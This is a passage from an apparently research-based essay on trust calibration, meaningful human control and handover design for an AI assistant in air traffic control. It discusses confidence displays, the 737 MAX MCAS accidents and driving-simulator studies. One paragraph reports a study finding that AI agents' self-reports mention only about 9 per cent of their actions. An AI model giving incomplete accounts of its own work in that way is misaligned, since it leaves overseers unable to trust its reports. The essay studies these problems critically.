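Gaze could help separate these cases, since it shows whether the controller looked at the clearance. But a controller who stops looking may trust the assistant or just be busy, and one who looks may take nothing in, like Bainbridge's operators who wrote down readings without noticing them. Okamura considers gaze, heart rate and brain activity promising but says researchers still need to establish how they relate to trust. For now, the best evidence comes from comparing which outputs controllers accept with an independent record of which were right.

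### Confidence displays and prompts

In the classic experiment on live confidence displays, McGuirl and Sarter (2006, *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. Fifteen pilots knew only its overall reliability, while the other fifteen saw continually updated information on its confidence.

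The pilots with the live display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. Ice on the tail and ice on the wing call for different, partly opposite responses, so a pilot who follows a wrong diagnosis has to notice the mistake and switch quickly to the other response.

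A display only helps if people act on it. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested prompts that appear only when someone seems to trust a system too much. Their method compares three quantities: the machine's chance of success, the person's estimate of that chance (their trust) and the person's own chance of success. It defines overtrust as two conditions that hold together:

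- the person's trust in the machine is higher than their confidence in themselves
- the machine's real chance of success is lower than the person's

The system infers the first condition from behaviour. Someone who chooses the automatic option presumably thinks it will do better than they would. For the second condition, the system needs an estimate of how well the person and the automation would each do.

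In the experiment, participants flew a simulated drone along a road and looked for potholes, either by checking each image themselves or by leaving it to the drone. The drone was right 90 per cent of the time until a thunderstorm began after the sixth checkpoint, when its reliability fell to 50 per cent. An indicator showed its reliability throughout. Participants knew that people got about 75 per cent right on average. One group received no prompts. The others received a warning sign, a falling tone, a written message or a cartoon drone with expressive eyes if they repeatedly chose the automatic option in the storm. Each figure below is an average over six checkpoints:

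| Prompt | Checked by hand, good weather | Checked by hand, storm | Correct results, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Participants without prompts did not significantly change their behaviour, despite the thunder, poor visibility and reliability indicator, but all four groups with prompts did. The written message that their choice "might not be a good idea" worked best. The group that received it was also significantly better than the group without prompts at telling potholes from sound road (d′ of 0.92 against 0.38). The differences in the share of correct results were not statistically significant.

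The experiment's results describe only the 116 of 194 participants who coped with the simulator, because the other 78 flew off course and did not finish. Some of what the system treated as overtrust may have been sensible. Okamura and Yamada expected a manual check to take 15 seconds, an automatic one 10 seconds and the flight between checkpoints another 10. Checking all 22 required points by hand would have taken 550 seconds, but participants had only 510, so they had a good reason to use the drone sometimes, even when they knew it was less accurate.

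It is also unclear whether the message changed anyone's trust, because participants may just have been following its advice, relying on the prompt instead of the drone. The system could give good prompts only because the experimenters had set the drone's reliability. A real assistant able to detect that it was worse than the operator could return the task, instead of letting the operator choose the assistant and then advising against that choice.

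In later experiments for his dissertation, Okamura found that the method also worked when conditions switched between encouraging overtrust and undertrust, and in a continuous task in which people shared the steering of a drone. Research has since moved from showing information constantly towards giving cues selectively, partly because watching a display adds to workload. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes one such method, Pred-RC, which decides when to show the system's confidence by predicting how the cue would affect reliance.

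These results don't necessarily contradict McGuirl and Sarter's. Their participants were professional pilots who had 28 approaches in which to learn what the display meant, while Okamura and Yamada's were members of the public who had less than nine minutes. Okamura and Yamada suggest that people might have learned to use the indicator in a longer session.

### Assistants that respond to the operator's trust

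By 2025, live confidence information had become a starting point for further experiments. Srinivasan and Thomason showed it to all participants and studied what else was needed. In one of their tasks, doctors diagnosed 30 invented patients. For each patient, a doctor made a diagnosis, saw the assistant's diagnosis and confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. The assistant was simulated, and its confidence was accurate, so a diagnosis given with 80 per cent confidence had an 80 per cent chance of being right.

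Trust still affected the doctors' decisions. When it was high, they accepted 26 per cent of the assistant's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 per cent when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent otherwise. So a doctor with more trust accepts more good and bad advice, even when the screen shows an accurate confidence figure.

Srinivasan and Thomason then had the assistant adapt to the user's trust, giving reasons for its recommendation when trust was low and reasons it might be wrong when trust was high. Across the experiments with doctors and with members of the public answering science questions, this reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 per cent and improved decision accuracy by up to 20 per cent. Forcing people to pause also reduced overreliance, but not underreliance. The general approach also worked with a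 real language model as the assistant.

These results are encouraging, but the assistant responds to how much people trust it, not to whether that trust matches its reliability. Low trust in a poor assistant is calibrated, and supporting arguments might then persuade people to accept bad advice. This would be a particular risk in heavy traffic with the assistant that is right only 60 per cent of the time. A designer would need to make the assistant respond to the gap between trust and reliability, which requires a good estimate of both.

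Estimating trust is already difficult. Srinivasan and Thomason tried several ways of predicting it from people's interactions with the assistant, but none identified moments of high and low trust accurately enough. In their successful experiments, they asked people about their trust after every decision. Controllers can't answer such a question after every clearance, and they can't always pause while an aircraft approaches. Estimating workload poses a similar problem.

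A system that estimates both workload and trust would also adapt in two ways at once. The controller might get an explanation for one clearance and none for the next, depending on an estimate they can't see. The handover itself may also affect trust. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* warns that pilots may rely less on a system after it infers that they are overloaded and abruptly takes control. The argument is theoretical, but it fits the earlier calculation in which two out of three changes came at the wrong time.

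### Learning where an assistant fails

An alternative is to prepare operators for the assistant's failures. Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that trust can rest on: performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). Trust that rests on only one can be fragile. A controller who knows only that the assistant has been right all month can't tell whether it will cope with the first snowfall, but one who knows that it estimates spacing from camera images can guess that it won't.

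De Visser and colleagues report that combining accuracy information with training on realistic scenarios worked best against the tendency to blame the whole system for one faulty part. The combination produced the best pattern of checking and the best response times.

Ventura and colleagues tested disclosure with 418 people from a representative British sample. Participants judged 15 AI assessments of skin lesions after one of five introductions. One introduction gave no examples, and three others gave examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions, or one of each. The fifth also demonstrated that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction. Only this introduction reliably affected calibration, and only in people's judgements of individual cases.

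Calibration did not improve steadily over the 15 cases, but the participants had little to learn from because they never found out which predictions were right. The set of cases they saw explained much more of the variation than the introduction did.

Operators at work may also lack feedback. A controller who rejects a recommendation usually doesn't learn whether it would have worked. Okamura and Yamada point out that people need new evidence to change their trust, but won't get it unless they first change their behaviour. For example, a controller who never uses the assistant in fog can't discover that an update has made it reliable in those conditions. Instructors can provide that evidence in a simulator by replaying the same traffic with the rejected recommendation accepted.

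People may learn more about a machine by working with it than by watching it. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, reports first evidence from simulations that people calibrate their trust more accurately when they act jointly with a machine. If this also holds in control rooms, an assistant that takes over whole tasks would deprive controllers of the experience they need to judge it.

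Training before use can't cover every situation, so the assistant also needs to communicate its limits as they arise. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, argue that giving people information to build or calibrate their trust won't be enough for people and AI to work well together in the long run. They want assistants to anticipate the operator's needs and to give timely warning when an assistant lacks the resources for a task. Their criteria for this draw on a literature review and have yet to be tested in a planned study with participants.

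Warnings and explanations are also only as reliable as the assistant's reports about itself. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that AI agents' reports on their own work mentioned only about 9 per cent of the actions the agents had taken, and tended to describe outcomes. A user could learn what the agent claimed to have achieved, but often not how. For an air traffic assistant, a separate log of its actions would be a better basis for trust than its own summary.

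### How controllers work with imperfect tools

Field studies show how professionals calibrate their trust without these interventions. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed work in two British air traffic operations rooms and watched trainees in simulators. They also held discussions, averaging about an hour, with 12 controllers and with instructors at a training college.

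The controllers use software that warns them when aircraft may come too close together. One said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool pointed out "were never conflicts", and that the skill lay in weeding these out. Another thought a tool was right 90 per cent of the time but had learned to be careful in certain situations: "I've been caught out here before." Procter and Rouncefield describe the controllers' trust in a tool as having contours, like a map, with regions where it is higher or lower.

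Controllers learn what a tool is good for and where it fails partly through tips from others in their watch, the group that shares their shift pattern. Different watches use the same tools in somewhat different ways.

In *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) describe how controllers who are unsure recognise unusual cases from their own or a colleague's experience, use their understanding of how the tool works, and compare its output with that of other tools. For example, the conflict detection they use in upper airspace works from clearances that controllers have already issued. A controller who knows this can see why it might flag a conflict that their next instruction will prevent. Controllers are also trained never to rely solely on tools for a decision.

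This is high resolution and high specificity in Lee and See's sense, and it shows that a tool doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. The studies explain how trust becomes calibrated in practice, but they don't measure how well calibrated it is, because they did not compare the controllers' judgements with records of the tools' performance. A controller who says that half the alerts are spurious may be right, or may sometimes dismiss a real one.

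The same methods may not work as well with an adaptive assistant. Controllers can share tips about a fixed tool because it behaves the same way for all of them and from week to week. If the assistant's thresholds differ between controllers, a colleague's tip may not apply. If the assistant keeps learning, a weakness that the watch has learned to avoid may disappear while another appears. Cross-checking also takes time, which controllers lack in heavy traffic.

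Procter and Rouncefield consider two possible roles for future AI agents in air traffic control. The agent could control a sector under a controller's supervision, or make recommendations to a controller who controls the sector. They note that supervision alone could erode controllers' skills, and that British controllers must already control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to remain qualified. Regular practice should also help controllers calibrate their trust, because they can't compare the assistant's ability with their own if they no longer know how good they are.

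### Is calibrated trust the right target?

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have stretched the idea of calibrated trust too far. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the path in fog, with a storm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, but the path has no shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and injures their head. The tool deserved trust on the question it answered. But the hiker might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone more experienced, and calibrated trust in the tool did not help with that choice.

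Benk and Sokol distinguish small worlds, in which people know the options and possible outcomes, from large worlds, in which they don't and perhaps can't. Calibration requires a standard of correctness that stays the same while someone measures trust against it. It also assumes that the person is choosing between the right options. Benk and Sokol accept that these conditions hold in small worlds, but say that many studies of complex decisions meet them only by simplifying the decision into a different one.

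They also distinguish decisions from decisions about how to decide. Choosing a path is a first-order decision, while choosing whether to follow a rule, take a small step and see what happens, or delegate to a tool is second-order. Above both is the question of what the goals and options are. In their view, research on trust treats delegation as the whole problem, when it is only one of several strategies.

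In air traffic control, some of an assistant's outputs clearly have right answers. Two aircraft on their present courses either will come closer than the permitted minimum or they won't. The answer can be hard to establish afterwards, because a controller who gets a warning will usually turn one of the aircraft, but a simulation can show what would have happened. Overreliance and underreliance are meaningful for such tasks, and Benk and Sokol don't deny this.

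The best order for aircraft to use a runway is less clear. One order may save fuel, another may shorten the longest delay and a third may leave the controller more time for the other airport. Whether an assistant is "right 80 per cent of the time" therefore depends on somebody's choice of priorities. For a combination of events that nobody foresaw, such as a medical emergency on board during a drone sighting, there may be no meaningful reliability figure. An assistant is also most likely to hand control back in such cases.

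Lee and See say that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand fully and no procedure covers the situation, and that it matters less in stable, well-structured work. Benk and Sokol say that calibration makes sense only when the problem is well defined. If both accounts are right, trust matters most in the situations where it is hardest to tell whether it is calibrated.

Even so, the argument is a stronger objection to the usual experiments than to the idea of calibrated trust. In many experiments, people can only accept or reject a recommendation. Lee and See acknowledge that real reliance is more graded, and the British controllers show how. They may ignore a warning, watch the aircraft for a while, consult another tool or ask a colleague. The controllers choose between these second-order strategies by knowing where each tool is weak. Calibrated trust helps them choose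 a strategy, but it can't determine what their goals should be.

Benk and Sokol want researchers to judge how a decision was made as well as its outcome. They concede that this is difficult, since few people would call the injured hiker's choice a success. Air traffic controllers already do some of this. Procter and Rouncefield report that controllers regard it as bad controlling to pass an aircraft to the next sector other than as agreed, apparently even if nothing goes wrong. A test of an assistant could likewise record whether controllers checked the right things and considered the alternatives, as well as how often they accepted wrong advice.

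Whether to delegate a task is a second-order decision, and adaptive automation is unusual because it makes that decision for the operator. A controller may know that the assistant is right only 60 per cent of the time in heavy traffic. If heavy traffic also triggers the assistant to take over, that knowledge is useful only if the controller can refuse the handover or has time to check the assistant's work.

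## What makes human control meaningful rather than nominal?

A controller who may refuse a handover but has no time to consider it has only nominal control of the assistant. The stronger kind of control is usually called meaningful human control, a term from the debate on autonomous weapons. An early use is in *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by the British campaign group Article 36. The UK government had promised that weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 welcomed the promise but asked the government to define "human control". A person would set some mission parameters even for a fully autonomous weapon, and Article 36 did not consider that sufficient control.

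The group wanted control over each individual attack and listed three requirements. The people responsible must have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects. A human operator must start the attack with a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. Article 36 (2015) later told members of parliament that control must mean more than pressing a button in response to a computer prompt.

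An assistant that acts unless the controller vetoes it fails this standard, because nobody has to take a positive action. Routine clearances are not attacks, and approving each one might take more time than the assistant saves. But a designer who doesn't require a positive action needs another way to make sure that a person is in control.

The term soon became less precise. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that people dropped the reference to individual attacks. The term could then mean control over a whole weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. Similarly, a tower controller may control each clearance, which tasks the assistant does, or only whether it is switched on.

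### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers an influential definition based on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a person in the street who needs help, recognise that they ought to go out, and still be unable to. Their behaviour doesn't respond to that reason, so they lack the control that responsibility requires. The paper treats an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and adapts both conditions to it.

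They call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. Checking this means asking what the system would do if those reasons or facts were different. Their example is a program that correctly sorted photographs of wolves and huskies, but by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

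A tower assistant could make the same mistake. Suppose it always lets air ambulances land first, which looks like a response to medical urgency. If it has only learned to recognise their call signs, it will also give priority to an air ambulance flying home empty, but not to an airliner carrying a passenger who is having a heart attack.

The other condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The same person has to meet both parts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. None of them meets the condition. In a tower, the developer might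 know that the assistant is unreliable in fog, while the controller knows only that they will be held responsible for its effects.

Responsibility can also trace back to an earlier moment. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. The paper applies this to pilots and collision avoidance systems, which pilots normally follow in split-second emergencies. If the system stops a pilot from avoiding a collision, the pilot may be responsible for not having checked it beforehand. If the pilot did check it, and reasonably relied on engineers and inspectors for the rest, responsibility may trace back to those people.

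Accounts of meaningful human control differ on how much the person must understand. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) says people must understand how an AI system makes decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require people to understand its capabilities and effects, which is more realistic for a neural network, since its developers often can't explain a particular output.

Their definition also leaves open whose reasons count. A self-driving car should follow the traffic rules even if its driver interprets them differently. Similarly, an assistant that refuses to let two aircraft get closer than the permitted minimum may be tracking the regulator's reasons rather than the controller's. Meaningful control also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, and is culpable for that reason.

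The tracing condition is not enough on its own as a guide for control rooms, because one suitable person anywhere in the chain can satisfy it. That person could be a designer who fully understands the assistant and accepts responsibility for it, but is absent when it sends the wrong clearance. Designers therefore also need requirements for the person on duty.

### Four design properties in the tower

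*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) turns the two conditions into four properties that engineers can work on. The properties came from structured brainstorming among engineers, philosophers and designers, so they are proposals, not experimental findings.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want the system to have an explicit "moral operational design domain". Car engineers use "operational design domain" for the conditions in which automation can work, such as dry motorways. The moral version adds the conditions in which it ought to work. A tower assistant's technical domain might be a single runway, clear weather and working cameras. Its moral domain might exclude situations in which a pilot has declared an emergency, because someone then has to weigh the risk to one aircraft against the risk to another. The system also needs a way to stay inside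 these limits, as a geofence keeps a drone out of a forbidden area. An emergency call could suspend the assistant's authority to reorder landings. The researchers accept that moral boundaries will stay blurred, so people must be able to judge when to depart from them.

The person and the machine must also have compatible models of the task and of each other. In the classic failure, the driver thinks the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control. In the tower, the display has to show who is handling each aircraft. The assistant also needs a realistic model of the controller. If it treats silence as consent, it should at least wait while the controller is talking to another pilot.

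Ability, authority and responsibility have to match as well. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take this principle from earlier work on human-machine systems, and it can be written as an inequality:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. A veto gives a controller authority over an assistant's proposals, but the controller also needs time to consider them. Suppose each proposed clearance takes six seconds to consider. In a quiet hour the assistant proposes 30, which the controller can consider in three minutes, with half an hour available. In a busy hour it proposes 90, which would take nine minutes, but the controller's other work leaves only five. They can consider at most 50, so at least 40 clearances go out under their authority that they have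 not considered. The controller has the same veto in both hours, but in the busy one much of their control is nominal.

Finally, there should be explicit links between the machine's actions and the decisions of people who know that they are responsible. Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system should know at the time that it is one. For instance, a manager who shortens the veto period from fifteen seconds to ten should realise that this decides how many clearances will go out unexamined. Afterwards, an investigator should be able to start from any clearance and find the human decisions behind it, including who chose the veto period, who approved the latest software update and whether the controller opened the message. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say this may demand more than the original tracing condition, but they want people to be able to inspect the links.

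### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX, had a system called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down to prevent a stall. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, reported in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The sensor was faulty, so MCAS kept pushing the nose down when it should not have. Another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, also killing everyone on board.

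The design gave pilots the authority to override MCAS. They could use switches on the control column to move the nose back up, and other switches to cut the power to the motor that MCAS used. The same aircraft had the same problem the day before the accident, and its crew landed safely with help from a third pilot who was travelling in the cockpit.

The aircraft manuals and pilot training did not mention MCAS. According to the Indonesian report, as quoted by The Independent, this "made it difficult for the flight crew to diagnose problems". Boeing also assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would respond to a malfunction within three seconds. Both Lion Air crews took about eight seconds, according to NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*.

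Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond to an MCAS malfunction helped justify not testing those responses thoroughly. The company did not rate MCAS malfunctions as hazardous or catastrophic. Either rating would have required a more rigorous analysis, which could have exposed the problems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The investigators concluded that the assumptions about the crew's response were wrong, especially because MCAS activated repeatedly, a case that Boeing had not examined. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes them as finding the assumptions inconsistent with the "major" rating that Boeing had given such failures.

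In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board expressed concern that pilots' responses in two accidents did not match the assumptions behind the design. It also found that US guidance let manufacturers make such assumptions without clear direction on how to account for simultaneous alerts. The Flight Safety Foundation reported the board's chairman as saying that both crews had faced multiple alarms at once.

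MCAS failed the tracking condition because it responded to a sensor reading whether or not the aircraft was near a stall. The pilots knew that they were responsible for the aircraft but did not know what MCAS did, and its designers, who did know, misjudged what pilots would do. In terms of the inequality, the pilots' authority exceeded their ability.

Boeing's redesign addressed each of these faults. According to Boeing, MCAS now activates only if two sensors agree, and only once in response to a wrong reading. Pilots can always overcome its effect by pulling on the control column, and the manuals and training now cover it. Most of these changes improved the pilots' control by limiting what MCAS could do, while their formal authority hardly changed.

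The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish says such operators are in a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. The Indonesian investigators criticised Boeing's design and Lion Air's maintenance as well as the pilots, and found 31 pages missing from the maintenance logs.

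A veto can make a tower controller a moral crumple zone, the person blamed when the automation fails, because the log will record that the controller had ten seconds to object and didn't. *Human-controllable AI* suggests that accountability is clear when people can prove they met their reasonable control obligations at the critical stage. This standard protects controllers only if a person could have met those obligations in the time available.

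### Felt and measured control in a driving simulator

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few experiments designed to measure meaningful human control directly. The participants were 24 drivers aged 23 to 36 from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology. Each wore a virtual reality headset and held a steering wheel with a motor that could push against their hands. The car travelled along a two-way country road at a fixed 50 km/h, so participants controlled only the steering. They had to overtake slower vehicles while avoiding oncoming traffic.

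The experiment compared two ways of dividing the steering. In shared steering, driver and automation turned the wheel at the same time, so their forces added up and the driver could feel the automation's effort through the wheel. In all-or-nothing transfer, the automation stopped steering when the driver applied more than a small force, and gradually took over again after the driver had relaxed for a second. Each participant drove once by hand and then four times in each automated mode, in random order. At some point in every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. Participants knew that the automation might fail and that they had to intervene.

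After each automated drive, they rated seven statements from 1 to 10, for example that they had sufficient control, that the car understood their intentions and that they felt responsible. The researchers also measured what the drivers did:

| Measure | Shared steering compared with all-or-nothing transfer |
|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | Shorter by 1.33 standard deviations |
| Greatest steering force by the driver | Lower by 0.57 |
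| Shortest time to collision | Longer by 0.35 |
| Number of interventions | Higher by 1.37 |
| Opposing steering forces, steering corrections, smoothness, deviation from the planned path | No clear difference |

Participants also rated shared steering higher for control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust. Responsibility scores were high in both modes and did not differ clearly.

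These results favour shared steering, but some of the comparisons are uneven. The researchers defined an intervention in shared steering as the start of a conflict between the two steering forces, and in the all-or-nothing mode as a force strong enough to switch the automation off. They also used different signals to time reactions in the two modes, so part of the difference in results may come from the definitions. The longer time to collision is better evidence of a real benefit, though the effect is smaller. The all-or-nothing mode also had no takeover warnings, and a better design might have improved its results.

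George and colleagues predicted 15 relationships between feelings and behaviour and confirmed one, that drivers felt less understood when they and the automation pushed the wheel in opposite directions. That feeling was partly an illusion, because the car followed a recorded path and had no model of the driver's intentions.

Slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control, the opposite of what George and colleagues expected. One possible reason is that people who feel in control become complacent and pay less attention. George and colleagues doubt this because shared steering had both faster reactions and higher control scores. However, their statistical model held the steering mode constant, so complacency could still explain the pattern within each mode. They also suggest that late reactions require larger corrections, which may make people feel more powerful. The result might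 also be chance (p = 0.014), since one false positive would be unsurprising among 15 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

The study had too few participants to show how people in general respond to shared steering, but it shows why a questionnaire is not enough to establish that a driver has control. A driver can feel understood by a car that has no information about what they want. Drivers also accepted responsibility after the researchers told them they were responsible, even in a mode where they were less successful at keeping clear of the motorcycle. An operator in a moral crumple zone might give equally high scores.

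### Does more automation mean less control?

On the ten-level scale of automation, the person's share of control shrinks at each step as the machine's grows. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the implication that more automation must mean less human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions, so a design can have a lot of both. A digital camera, for instance, sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer chooses the picture and the moment.

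Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argue that the person in control doesn't have to be close to the action in time or space. They discuss a proposal that commanders can keep control of an autonomous weapon by following NATO's targeting procedures, even if no operator takes part in the final attack. They accept this in principle but doubt that it would work today. Commanders may be unable to make the judgements required before using the weapon, such as how accurate it is, whether it can comply with the laws of war in that particular place and how well it resists tampering.

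Automation can increase without reducing human control, but this tends to happen where mistakes are easy to correct. A photographer sees the result at once and can take another picture. An air traffic controller who notices a wrong landing clearance may have only seconds to correct it, and Bainbridge's argument about lost skills applies more strongly the less controllers do themselves. MCAS added automation and reduced pilots' control, and its redesign restored some of that control by restricting the automation.

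Operators' preferences support this view, though they can't settle the question. In Verhagen's experiments on morally sensitive situations, people preferred being more involved to giving the machine more autonomy. They also took on more moral responsibility when the machine explained the possible consequences. Such explanations could help create the awareness of responsibility that tracing requires, as long as the person can still change the outcome.

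### Supervisor, teammate or commander

Researchers also disagree about what control involves. In the traditional view, a person supervises the machine and intervenes when necessary. Tsamados and colleagues argued in 2024 that control of modern AI systems is better understood as something people and machines produce together than as supervision by humans alone. The driving experiment gives this view some support, because drivers stayed more involved when they shared the steering than when they waited to intervene.

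Shared control is harder to apply in a control tower, because a controller and an assistant can't each issue part of a clearance. But they could build the landing order together. The assistant might propose an order, the controller move one aircraft, and the assistant then rearrange the others around that choice. The controller would then have thought about the order before any clearance went out, which the power to veto the assistant's proposal does not ensure.

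In a military version of the dispute, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing control with command. They argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They prefer a commander who states the aim and the limits and lets subordinates work out how to achieve the aim. This objection applies more to Article 36, which demands a positive action in each attack, than to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who already allow control at a distance. The command model also depends on trust between commanders and subordinates, and a human subordinate can be held accountable for exceeding the limits.

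That difference is central to the argument over calling machines teammates. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, describes AI as both a tool and a possible collaborator, but insists that people keep the leading role and final authority. Xu also reports the objection from Shneiderman and others that the idea of teaming risks a loss of human oversight and control. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly tells developers to avoid personifying AI.

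Calling a controller and an assistant a "team" matters if it changes what people expect. A human colleague who is unsure will usually say so, will notice that the controller has gone quiet, and can lose their licence for a serious mistake. An assistant may do none of this unless someone has designed it to, and it can't be responsible for its mistakes. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that both people and machines can have ability and authority, but only people can have responsibility. If the "team" makes a mistake, the controller, designers and managers have to answer for all of it. Designers can use findings about coordination from research on teamwork without using the word "team", which has little benefit in a tower.

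### Can anyone test for it?

The most basic objection to meaningful human control is that it is too vague to be useful. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge critics who call it ill-defined. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tries to resolve an ambiguity in the concept so that designers can apply it. Calvert (2025) observes in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* that attempts to make it practical have so far diverged. The UN's group of experts on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead (Hepworth and colleagues), but this is no easier to measure.

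Researchers have tried to measure meaningful control in several ways. Calvert's method for automated driving assesses how far each person involved can exert meaningful control, then produces a score. Verhagen's method combines objective and subjective indicators of tracing with people's reasons for the outcomes. A single score could be misleading if a well-informed designer made up for a pilot who had never heard of the system. Separate results for each person and each condition would be more useful.

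Some parts of the concept are easy enough to test in a tower simulator. Engineers can test tracking by replaying the same traffic with one change at a time. The assistant's landing order should change if a vehicle enters the runway, but not if only the brightness of the camera picture changes. Instructors can test whether a veto gives real control by inserting wrong clearances and counting how many the controller stops in time. If a controller stops 18 out of 20 in light traffic but 6 out of 20 in heavy traffic, the veto is largely nominal in heavy traffic, even if the controller reports feeling in control on a questionnaire.

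A simulator can't determine which reasons the assistant should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may agree on their definition and still disagree about whether a particular system meets it. Two controllers can watch the same replay and reach opposite conclusions about the assistant if only one of them thinks saving fuel justifies keeping a small aircraft waiting.

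## What must a handover specify, and how much time does it need?

Whether a controller can stop a wrong clearance depends partly on how they took over the aircraft. If the assistant hands it over partway through an approach, the controller has to catch up while the aircraft keeps flying towards the runway. Designers therefore have to decide in advance how a handover works and how early it has to start.

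### The parts of a handover

Pilots already have a routine for this. One says "you have control", the other answers "I have control", and the first keeps flying until the answer comes. A handover between a person and an assistant needs the same certainty. It has seven parts:

1. The condition is the circumstance in which control passes, such as a vehicle entering the runway while an aircraft is on approach.
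2. The signal tells the person that a handover has begun.
3. The information passed is what the person needs to know to take the task: which aircraft it is, where it is, what has gone wrong and what the assistant has already told the pilot.
4. The time budget is the time between the signal and the moment by which the person must have acted.
5. The acknowledgement shows that the person has noticed the signal.
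6. The confirmation establishes who now has control.
7. The fallback is what happens if nobody responds in time.

The assistant should keep the task until the controller confirms that they have it. This confirmation should have its own button, separate from the one that acknowledges the alarm. A controller who silences an alarm has only noticed it, and may need another 20 seconds to understand the situation. If the assistant gives up the task at that point, nobody is handling the aircraft in the meantime.

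In a 2014 study by Merat and colleagues, drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control of an automated car when the automation switched itself off without first asking them to take over. Alexander Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, describes the study and suggests that the drivers were slow partly because they had to work out for themselves why the car had changed mode.

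In another 2014 study, by Naujoks and colleagues, the automation disconnected as it asked the driver to take over, and drivers took 6.9 seconds on average to respond. The car was travelling at 50 km/h and would have crossed the lane markings after about 13 seconds, so most drivers had time to spare. At 100 km/h on the same path, it would have crossed them after about 6.5 seconds, before the average driver had responded.

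### What makes a handover consistent

A handover is consistent if the same circumstances always produce the same transfer with the same signal, and no transfer is silent. If a blocked runway makes the assistant return an aircraft to the controller on Monday but send it into a holding pattern on Tuesday, the controller can't prepare for either. If two different transfers share one sound, the controller has to read the screen to find out which has happened. After a silent transfer, the controller may believe that the assistant is still handling the aircraft.

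One way to check a design for consistency is to write down every state and every transition between states. For the assistant in the remote tower, a simple version might look like this:

| Who has the aircraft | Condition | Signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Traffic rises above the agreed level | Double tone, label turns blue | Assistant has the aircraft |
| Assistant | Traffic falls, or a problem appears with enough time left | Single tone, reason on screen | Handback pending, assistant keeps the aircraft |
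| Assistant, handback pending | Controller confirms | Label turns white | Controller has the aircraft |
| Assistant, handback pending | Nobody confirms in time | Alarm | Fallback: assistant tells the pilot to go around |
| Assistant | A problem appears with too little time left | Alarm | Fallback: assistant tells the pilot to go around |
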